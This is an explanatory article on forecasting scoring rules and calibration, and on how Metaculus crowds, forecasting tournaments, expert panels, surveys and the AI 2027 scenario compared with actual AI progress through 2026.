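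Some scoring rules that look sensible lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, which would encourage forecasters to exaggerate. On whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, and 0% would score higher still.

### Scoring a whole range of values

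Forecasts of numbers and dates need a different rule, because the forecaster spreads probability over many values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

∫ (F(x) − 1[o ≤ x])² dx.

Here the question's allowed range runs from 0 to 1, F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most x, and 1[o ≤ x] is 1 if the true answer o is at most x and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the Brier scores for the question "Will the answer be at most x?" over every x in the range. Forecasters get the best expected score on each of those yes/no questions by reporting the probability they believe, so reporting their true beliefs also gives the best expected score overall.

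Suppose a question asks for the top score on a benchmark, from 0 to 100, and the answer is 70. A forecaster who was certain it would be 60 is wrong about every threshold between 60 and 70, a tenth of the range, and right about all the others, so their CRPS is 0.10. Spreading their probability evenly from 40 to 80 would have given 0.058. Spreading it evenly over the whole range, which requires no knowledge, would have given 0.123.

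For continuous questions, the log score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the true answer, and the rest of the forecast doesn't affect it. The forecaster who spread their probability from 40 to 80 would get the same very bad log score for an answer of 81 as for 99, because they gave no probability to either. Their CRPS would be 0.143 for 81 and 0.323 for 99, so the near miss is penalized less. Metaculus adds a small amount of probability everywhere in the range to prevent infinite penalties.

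### Forecasts that change over time

Most people on Metaculus update their forecasts, so the platform has to decide which one to score. It averages the score over the time a question is open, counting each forecast for as long as it stands. Suppose a question is open for ten months and resolves Yes. A forecaster says 30% for eight months, then 95% for the last two, after the company involved makes an announcement. The time-averaged Brier score is

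0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.39.

The same forecaster would get 0.0025 if scored only at the end. Time-averaging encourages people to forecast early and keep their forecasts up to date, but it also makes a record look worse than scoring only the final forecast does. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* put the Community Prediction's Brier score at 0.126 across all questions and times. A commenter later got 0.092 from Metaculus's track record page for roughly the same questions, because the page scores forecasts at resolution by default.

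Time-averaging needs a correction for questions that can resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the days before resolution, forecasters could gain by predicting nearly 100% at the start, when the question can only resolve Yes, and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore gives everyone a score of zero for the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close.

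Its worked example gives a person a 20% chance of losing their job this week and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Without the zeros, honest forecasts would average 36 points and the trick would average 68. With the zeros, honest forecasts average 56 points and the trick averages 48. The zeros also mean that a correct forecast earns few points if the question resolves very early.

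### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus turns log scores into two kinds of points, and higher is better for both. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who gives every outcome the same chance. For a yes/no question it is

100 × (log₂(p) + 1),

where p is now the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0. If the event happens, 70% earns 49 points and 95% earns 93. If it doesn't, they lose 74 and 332.

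The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

100 × (ln(p) − the average of ln(p) for the other forecasters).

Suppose three people give 70%, 50% and 20% to an event that happens. Their Peer scores are about +79, +29 and −108, which add up to zero, as Peer scores always do. A hard question gives everyone a poor log score, but the differences between them remain. Brier and Baseline scores can't distinguish skill from easy questions this way, so comparing a Brier score on AI questions with one on elections is risky.

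The Community Prediction's average Peer score is 14.8, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and it has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. But a Peer score can't show whether the crowd as a whole understands AI, because forecasters don't lose points for a mistake they all make.

Prizes can weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. In Metaculus tournaments, a forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, which makes it more attractive to gamble on a very high total. Metaculus considers the method "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then matters less. A tournament in which a single new model could settle a dozen questions may not have enough independent ones.

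### Building a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst sorts forecasts into groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each group, the analyst plots the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. Points below it mean events happened less often than forecast.

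Here are three forecasters on the same 100 questions, of which 30 resolve Yes.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% on 60 questions, 60% on the other 40 | 6 of 60, 24 of 40 | 0.15 |
| C | 5% on the same 60, 80% on the same 40 | 6 of 60, 24 of 40 | 0.17 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. C is overconfident, so C's points on a calibration plot would fall on both sides of the diagonal. C still gets a better Brier score than A because C gives higher probabilities to the questions that are more likely to resolve Yes.

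The Brier score combines both qualities. If f is the share of all questions that resolve Yes, the average score is

f(1 − f) − separation + miscalibration,

where separation is the variance of the groups' actual frequencies and miscalibration is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency. For all three forecasters, f(1 − f) is 0.21. B subtracts 0.06 for separation. C subtracts the same 0.06 but adds 0.0175 for miscalibration.

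Groups with few questions easily distort calibration curves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) plots curves for three language models on 568 Metaculus questions, and Claude's spikes between 50% and 60%, where there were only three questions and all resolved Yes. The paper also plots each group at the midpoint of its range, which can make good forecasts near 0% or 100% look bad. If a crowd forecasts 2% and those events happen 2% of the time, its forecasts still appear at 5%.

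Questions that resolve before their deadlines also bias calibration curves. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured the effect on 2,018 yes/no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 were scheduled to resolve after that month, but including them raised the frequency of Yes, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this bias on its track record page, according to Lehmann, but anyone who downloads the data has to remove such questions themselves.

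### The first look at the AI questions

A July 2021 analysis covered the 64 Metaculus AI questions that had resolved by then. It used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

Of the 64 questions, 41 were yes/no, mostly about whether some development would occur by a certain date. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of these would resolve Yes, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent and the probabilities correct, 11 or fewer would resolve Yes about 2.5% of the time. This suggests forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. But AI outcomes tend to be correlated, which makes a lopsided result more likely to occur by chance. In the same analysis, using the more cautious forecasters' probabilities (the 25th percentile) raised the chance of a result that low to 25%.

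The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if its forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, so the score did not reveal the crowd's lean towards Yes. Of these questions, 27% resolved Yes. Forecasting 27% every time would have scored 0.196, although nobody could have known that share in advance.

Of the 16 numeric questions, eight resolved towards faster progress than forecast and eight towards slower progress. But forecasters were far too confident. Only two answers fell within the crowd's 25–75% range, when about eight should have. If the ranges had been right and the questions independent, two or fewer would fall within them about 0.2% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the lean towards Yes, but it doesn't indicate whether AI progress will be faster or slower than forecast.

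The remaining seven were date questions, six of which had resolved earlier than predicted. Most of the other date questions were still open, so the resolved ones were bound to be mostly early arrivals. When the analysis included the open questions, there was weak evidence that progress had been slower than predicted. Only two of the five milestones that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to arrive by the time of the analysis had done so. Open Philanthropy later summarized the analysis as weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress, which seems right.

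### The dispute over "near chance"

In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, nearly twice its score across all questions. It described this as close to random, since always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. It also noted that the Metaculus Prediction, the site's weighted forecast at the time, scored much better in the same category, at 0.168, and that other Metaculus categories also contained AI questions.

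Metaculus (2023) replied on May 30 with an analysis by three of its staff. They combined four AI categories, which gave them 64 yes/no questions (coincidentally the same number as in 2021) and 88 questions about numbers or dates.

| Forecast | 64 yes/no questions (Brier) | 88 number and date questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
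| No knowledge (50%, or an even spread) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Community Prediction's error was 17% lower than the uninformed forecast's on yes/no questions and 44% lower on the other questions. Metaculus concluded that its forecasts "robustly outperform naïve baselines" and that the critic's figure came from a small subset of the questions.

Metaculus was right that a Brier score of 0.207 is not what guessing would produce. A crowd with no information that gave either 25% or 75% to each of the 64 questions would lean the wrong way on about 32 of them, for an average score of 0.31. It would score 0.207 or better less than once in a thousand tries.

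But a constant forecast of 50% is a very easy baseline to beat. Metaculus reports that about 70% of the yes/no questions on its main feed resolve No. If the 64 AI questions followed that pattern, someone who knew nothing about AI and forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the Community Prediction. In the critic's category, about 36.5% of questions resolved Yes, and forecasting that percentage every time would have scored 0.232. The Metaculus Prediction's 0.182 is better than either score, so forecasters did seem to know something about individual questions that the median didn't reflect.

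The comparison for number and date questions has a similar weakness, because it depends on how wide a range the question writer allowed. If the writer doubles the range by adding values that everybody considers impossible, the crowd's CRPS halves because its errors are half as large relative to the range, but the even spread's average stays at about 0.17. Metaculus advises writers to choose ranges wide enough that the answer almost certainly falls inside, so an even spread will usually include many values that no sensible person would expect. Beating it by 44% is therefore real but modest evidence of skill.

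The gap between the two combined forecasts also depended on the scoring rule. The Community and Metaculus Predictions did about equally well on continuous questions by CRPS, but the Community Prediction was clearly ahead by log score, 0.97 to 0.84 (higher is better). Peter Mühlbacher, one of the reply's authors, explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that the Metaculus Prediction made this worse by extremizing. The log score penalizes that error much more heavily than CRPS does. This overconfidence is consistent with the narrow ranges of 2021, although the two sets of questions probably overlap.

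Another commenter asked for the data, noting that Metaculus had a conflict of interest in assessing itself. Mühlbacher directed them to the site's public interface for downloading questions and offered to share his code.

### What 64 questions can and cannot show

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still get a poor Brier score. If an event has probability p and the forecaster assigns it p, the expected score is p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between 29% and 71%. A crowd could therefore score badly just because its questions had probabilities near 50%.

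Luck also affects the score. To estimate how much, Metaculus simulated the outcomes of the 64 questions many times, assuming that each resolved Yes with the average probability the crowd had given it. The crowd was perfectly calibrated under this assumption, but it still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

For a simplified version, suppose the crowd forecasts either 25% or 75% on each of the 64 questions and is perfectly calibrated, so the less likely outcome happens a quarter of the time. Its Brier score on a question is 0.0625 if the likelier outcome happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. On average, the less likely outcome happens on 16 questions, which gives an average score of 0.1875. If it happens on 19, the average score is 0.211. The binomial probability of 19 or more is about 23%.

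| Number of questions | Chance that this calibrated crowd scores worse than 0.207 |
|---|---|
| 64 | 23% |
| 256 | 9% |
| 640 | A little over 1% |

A score of 0.207 on 64 questions could come from a calibrated crowd with slightly bad luck, or from a crowd whose "75%" events happen only 70% of the time. Metaculus correctly argued from this that the score did not show poor calibration, but for the same reason it did not show good calibration either. In the simplified example, reducing the typical error in the average score to 0.01 would take about 470 questions, more than seven times as many as Metaculus had.

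The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent. Outcomes in AI often aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Metaculus also drew a calibration curve for the 64 questions, with a 50% interval around each point. About half of the intervals touched the diagonal, as expected under perfect calibration. But with so few questions in each group, many imperfectly calibrated crowds would pass the same test. Metaculus warned that its AI categories include questions about laws, company funding and chip exports, and that accuracy on those doesn't guarantee accuracy about when AI will reach some ability.

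### The AI progress tournament

The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 avoids some of these problems. Its questions were about quantities, and Metaculus offered prize money. An analyst at Open Philanthropy sorted the 69 questions resolved by June 2023 into four kinds: benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of papers in various research fields, and economic indicators such as technology companies' market value.

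The analyst scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed. Its average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site. A forecast that spreads probability evenly scores zero. With natural logarithms, these averages mean that the tournament forecasts typically put about twice as much probability near the true answer as an even spread would, and forecasts across the site nearly nine times as much. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread.

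To test for bias, the analyst found the percentile of the forecast at which each answer fell. An answer was at the 90th percentile if the forecast gave a 90% chance to lower values. If forecasts are unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly over all percentiles, with half above the 50th. The analyst reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

| Questions | Result |
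|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Forecasters underestimated progress |
| Computing hardware | They overestimated it |
| Number of papers | They overestimated it |
| Economic indicators | They overestimated slightly, within the range of chance |
| All 69 together | No sign of bias |

The pooled result in the bottom row misleadingly makes forecasters look unbiased, because forecasts that were too low on benchmarks offset forecasts that were too high on other questions. The differences between benchmarks and each of the other three kinds of question were statistically significant in a regression (p < 0.01 for each), although in a second test the ranges for benchmarks and economics overlapped slightly.

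The analyst suggested that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it receives and its practical effects lag behind, but had doubts about this interpretation. One set of hardware questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

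When forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. Answers below the forecast's median fell more often in its bottom tenth than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as in the bottom tenth. The low average score therefore reflects overconfidence as well as hard questions.

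Scores did not seem to vary with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. They also were not clearly worse for questions that resolved about two years after closing than for those that resolved within a year. In an earlier and smaller set of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 continuous questions, with no evidence of bias, but 11 questions are too few to show that expertise explains the difference in scores.

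Mühlbacher, who then worked for Metaculus, asked whether the biases might be a statistical artefact, and how likely the analyst thought forecasters were to underestimate benchmarks again on new questions. The challenge is fair, since 69 questions in four groups average only 17 per group, and a few strong language models could have beaten expectations on several benchmarks at once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers some outside support for the benchmark result. It describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated benchmark progress between 2021 and 2023, though the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. But the experiment covered much the same years, so it can't show that the bias lasted.

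He also objected to scoring forecasts at the close. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, whereas a typical Metaculus question closes much nearer to its resolution. The site-wide average of 2.17 therefore includes many forecasts made when the answer was nearly clear. This is the best objection to the headline comparison, and it means the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 exaggerates how much worse the crowd is at forecasting AI. The objection doesn't affect the finding about benchmarks, which compares tournament questions with each other.

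He ended by arguing that beating an even spread 70% of the time can sound worse than it is. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities for the sum of two dice beats an even spread on only two-thirds of rolls. On the rest, the result is an unlikely sum, such as 2 or 12, to which the forecaster gave less probability than the even spread did.

### AI questions that resolved after 2023

All of these analyses stop by mid-2023, so they provide little evidence of how well the crowd has followed AI progress since then. Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of the AI questions that Metaculus resolved from 2024 to 2026. Metaculus has published a great deal about accuracy in that period, but *AI forecasting in 2026* and the analyses it summarizes assess AI systems as forecasters, on questions about every subject. The spring 2026 tournament included questions about AI, such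 as whether OpenAI would file to go public by March 15, but Metaculus did not score them separately.

Metaculus' *Track record improvements* (2018) announced date and category filters for the track record page, which anyone can use to check calibration on AI questions. But the categories caused the disagreement in 2023, and a reader could get very different answers depending on which of the several AI categories they pick and whether they leave the page on its default of scoring at resolution.

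The closest published study is Spiro's, which used 568 yes/no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The Community Prediction's Brier score was 0.084 on all of them, and 0.100 on the 414 left after removing questions whose answers the study's language models had probably seen in training. Neither score is specific to AI questions. The sample is also far smaller than Lehmann's 2,018 questions, partly because Spiro required at least 20 forecasters per question.

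Spiro gives separate results for technology questions, a broader group than AI. On the 16 that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the crowd's average probability was 25 percentage points higher than the share that resolved Yes. On the eight that resolved afterwards, it was 8 points lower than that share. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for overconfidence about technology, but also that the change could be noise. With eight questions, luck alone would typically shift the average error by about 14 points, so the second figure is compatible with no bias or with a milder version of the earlier lean towards expecting fast progress.

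A useful update would take all AI questions with deadlines between 2024 and 2026, including any that resolved early or that Metaculus annulled. It would score forecasts at a fixed point, say a quarter of the way through each question, and compare them with the share of similar questions that had resolved Yes in earlier years. Scoring questions about benchmarks separately from those about hardware, revenue and regulation would show whether the 2023 pattern persisted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and systematic tracking of which kinds of forecaster do best.

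## How forecasts made since 2022 compared with what happened

Nobody has scored Metaculus's recent AI questions as a group, but results are available for several other groups of forecasts made since 2022. These forecasts come from a tournament, a survey of people who follow AI closely, an expert panel, a detailed scenario and a poll of AI researchers.

### Forecasts made just before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They forecast 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute.

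Four of the results were about AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

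| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are presumably the chances of progress at least as fast as what occurred. If so, even an ideal forecaster should average about 50% on numerical questions, not close to 100%, because the actual result is as likely to fall in the top tenth of a good forecast as in the bottom tenth. The experts averaged well below 50%, and the superforecasters averaged far below it.

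Although cautious about AI, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

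Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the group beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change still isn't a good way to forecast AI. Anyone who had done so in 2022 for the best MATH score would have been less accurate than even the most cautious superforecaster.

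### The 2025 survey, question by question

AI Digest's survey covered a much shorter period. In the winter of 2024–25, 421 people gave forecasts for the end of 2025, and many expected rapid progress towards human-level AI. The table shows the results for the five benchmarks, including the later correction to OSWorld. Where OpenAI's o3 announcement changed the best known score during the survey, the table gives both figures.

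| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The last column comes from respondents who added a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. However, fewer than 40% of respondents gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld figure probably also predates the correction.

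The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the actual result because the errors of two groups happened to cancel out. Epoch AI found that the median was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. On the leaderboard, 138 people had forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. A different mix of early and late answers could have produced a median anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

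Cybench was the largest miss, partly because the organizers' starting score of 35% was out of date. The median respondent expected the log-odds of the score to rise by 1.11. The same rise from 45%, the best score anyone had measured, would have given a forecast of 71% and cut the 20-point error nearly in half.

Respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that companies were training their models specifically for this benchmark, and others that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and isn't sure why the score stopped at 81%. The models it had run had solved 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined to score 88%.

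The remaining questions were about risk, revenue and public opinion. The risk questions used OpenAI's own ratings of its models, before any safety measures.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rated at least "medium" | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk rated at least "medium" | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rated at least "high" | Medium | 30% | Yes |
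| Persuasion risk rated at least "high" | Medium | 40% | Voided |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The average Brier score on the three scored risk questions was 0.258, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Most of the error came from the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A model could reach the "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued, probably correctly, that models were unlikely to invent anything truly new, but they gave too little thought to the second route, which determined the outcome.

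Respondents expected public concern about technology to more than quadruple, but it rose by about half. A few forecast a figure above 5%, expecting job losses and worries about AI safety to become major public issues within the year.

People who thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later (p = 0.39). The first group made higher forecasts on average, but higher forecasts were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. Three employees of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters. They did especially well on Cybench and public concern, and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

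### How much of the revenue error came from the baseline

Revenue was the survey's most striking miss, because even a group unusually optimistic about AI expected barely half the actual figure. Only 58% of forecasters' 80% confidence ranges contained the result. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, forecast about $17 billion and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" the question.

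The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. The organizers had added an August 2024 figure of $3.6 billion for OpenAI to a projected $1 billion for Anthropic and $100 million for xAI. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion, so the total was closer to $6.4 billion.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. If respondents had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, the median would have been $21.8 billion. The extra $5.8 billion is 40% of the $14.4 billion error. Epoch AI attributes less of the error to the baseline. Many respondents who explained their reasoning assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which would remove only 22% of the error. The baseline's share could be even smaller, because the question gave the date of OpenAI's figure and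 some respondents may already have allowed for the missing months.

Most of the error therefore came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025, whereas respondents had expected it to double or triple.

Another possible explanation is that people confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly used annualized revenue, two clearly used the full-year total and 22 were unclear. Cotra misread the question, but it made little difference because she had multiplied the organizers' starting figure. Anyone who did the same would have ended up with an annualized forecast.

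### An expert panel overtaken within a year

LEAP is a Forecasting Research Institute panel whose members were chosen for their expertise. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined it in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
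|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, reached about when the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | About 3 hours | A model from April 2026 reached 3.1 hours |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
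| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was the clearest failure, as models passed the experts' median for 2030 more than four years early. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 23% of the experts were closer, having expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has updated the benchmark since the first forecasts, and the main set now has 295 problems. Scores from before and after the update are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction would explain a gap this large.

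The evidence from LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, is weaker than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, a level the median expert had expected only at the end of 2030. One reader noted in the comments that the set had 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best four models before it had each solved one. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. Counting only the highest score also favors lucky results. Still, Todd reports a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, so the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was almost certainly too low, even allowing for luck.

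The work-hours question also had an outdated baseline. The institute told panelists that generative AI had assisted with 2% of work hours in November 2024, but a later version of the same research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who expected 4% by the end of 2025 were predicting that use would double. If the 5.7% figure comes from the revised method, use grew by about 40% from that midpoint, so they overestimated how fast use was growing even though they underestimated how much people were using AI at work.

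The same problem affects the panel's longer forecast. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030, which is nine times the figure they had seen but only 4.4 times the revised figure.

Revenue again grew faster than forecast. The superforecasters expected it to triple in a year, from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $90 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic reached that total in about seven months. The total depends somewhat on how companies count sales through partners, but five months of the forecast period remained.

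Three of Todd's own five panel forecasts were within his ranges or on course to be, and the other two were much too low. He blames his errors partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but models stayed on the new one. He also thinks he focused too much on percentage points when extending benchmark scores. Todd scored himself and chose which forecasts to discuss, so his article is a less neutral test than a tournament with a fixed list of questions, though most of the outcomes he cites come from public data.

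### AI 2027 and its corrected curve

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project graded the scenario's numerical predictions in early 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Each grade is the pace of AI progress relative to the scenario, so 0.5 means AI was improving at half the scenario's speed.

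The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65, an average that counts each category, such as computing power or revenue, equally. The mean and median of the 15 individual predictions are higher, at 0.75 and 0.84, because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The project prefers the lower figure because it considers computing power less informative than direct measures of capability.

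| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the scenario appeared, so models made less than a fifth of the gain it predicted. OpenAI's value took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, rather than the predicted two. The project also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, mostly because it had overestimated the effect in early 2025.

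The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which predicted curve is used. The project's published graph of predicted 80% time horizons contained an error in its curve, and METR's measurements grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve. The project also compared the measurements with a typical path from its April 2025 model, chosen from paths in which AI surpasses human programmers in March 2027. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of that path.

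Readers who relied on the published curve would have expected progress about 50% faster than what occurred. The corrected path is a fairer test of the model behind the scenario, but it deserves somewhat less credit as a forecast because the project chose which path to compare after most of the results were known, even though the model was older.

*AI 2027* was among the most aggressive forecasts published in 2025, and progress that year was mostly slower than it predicted. The gap has since narrowed. Todd cites a later update from the project that put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. By September 2026, Anthropic, the largest AI company, had revenue of about $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest company.

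### Nearly thirty years early in mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future AI milestones. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium problems, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey.

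Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that AI systems solved two Millennium problems in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released another 706 significant results. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

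The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether the result marked the beginning of superintelligence.

The researchers' median estimate was therefore about 28 years too late, though a median shows little about how surprised each person should be. Someone whose median is 2054 may still give AI a 10% chance of succeeding by 2030. The median also depends on statistical choices. In earlier surveys in the same series, researchers matched a few years with probabilities, and analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers before combining the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski,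 2024) explains that fitting and combining the curves both require judgment. Different choices could have moved the 2054 date by years, but would very probably not have moved it close to 2026.

Other forecasts made before the proofs varied widely.

| Who forecast | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Traders on a small play-money market | July 2025 | 55% that AI would first solve a Millennium problem in 2025–2029 |
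| LEAP experts | 2025 | 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 that AI would solve one or help substantially |
| Metaculus forecasters | November 2025 | 38% that AI would solve the next Millennium problem to fall |
| Metaculus forecasters | June 2026 | Median of December 2035 for AI solving one independently |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | 10% that another would fall by the end of the year |

The market's odds are from Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem*, and the LEAP experts' 20% is from AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The experts disagreed strongly about 2040, with a quarter of them giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. The 38% forecast is from isinlor (2020), in *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, a question that doesn't require predicting when a proof will come.

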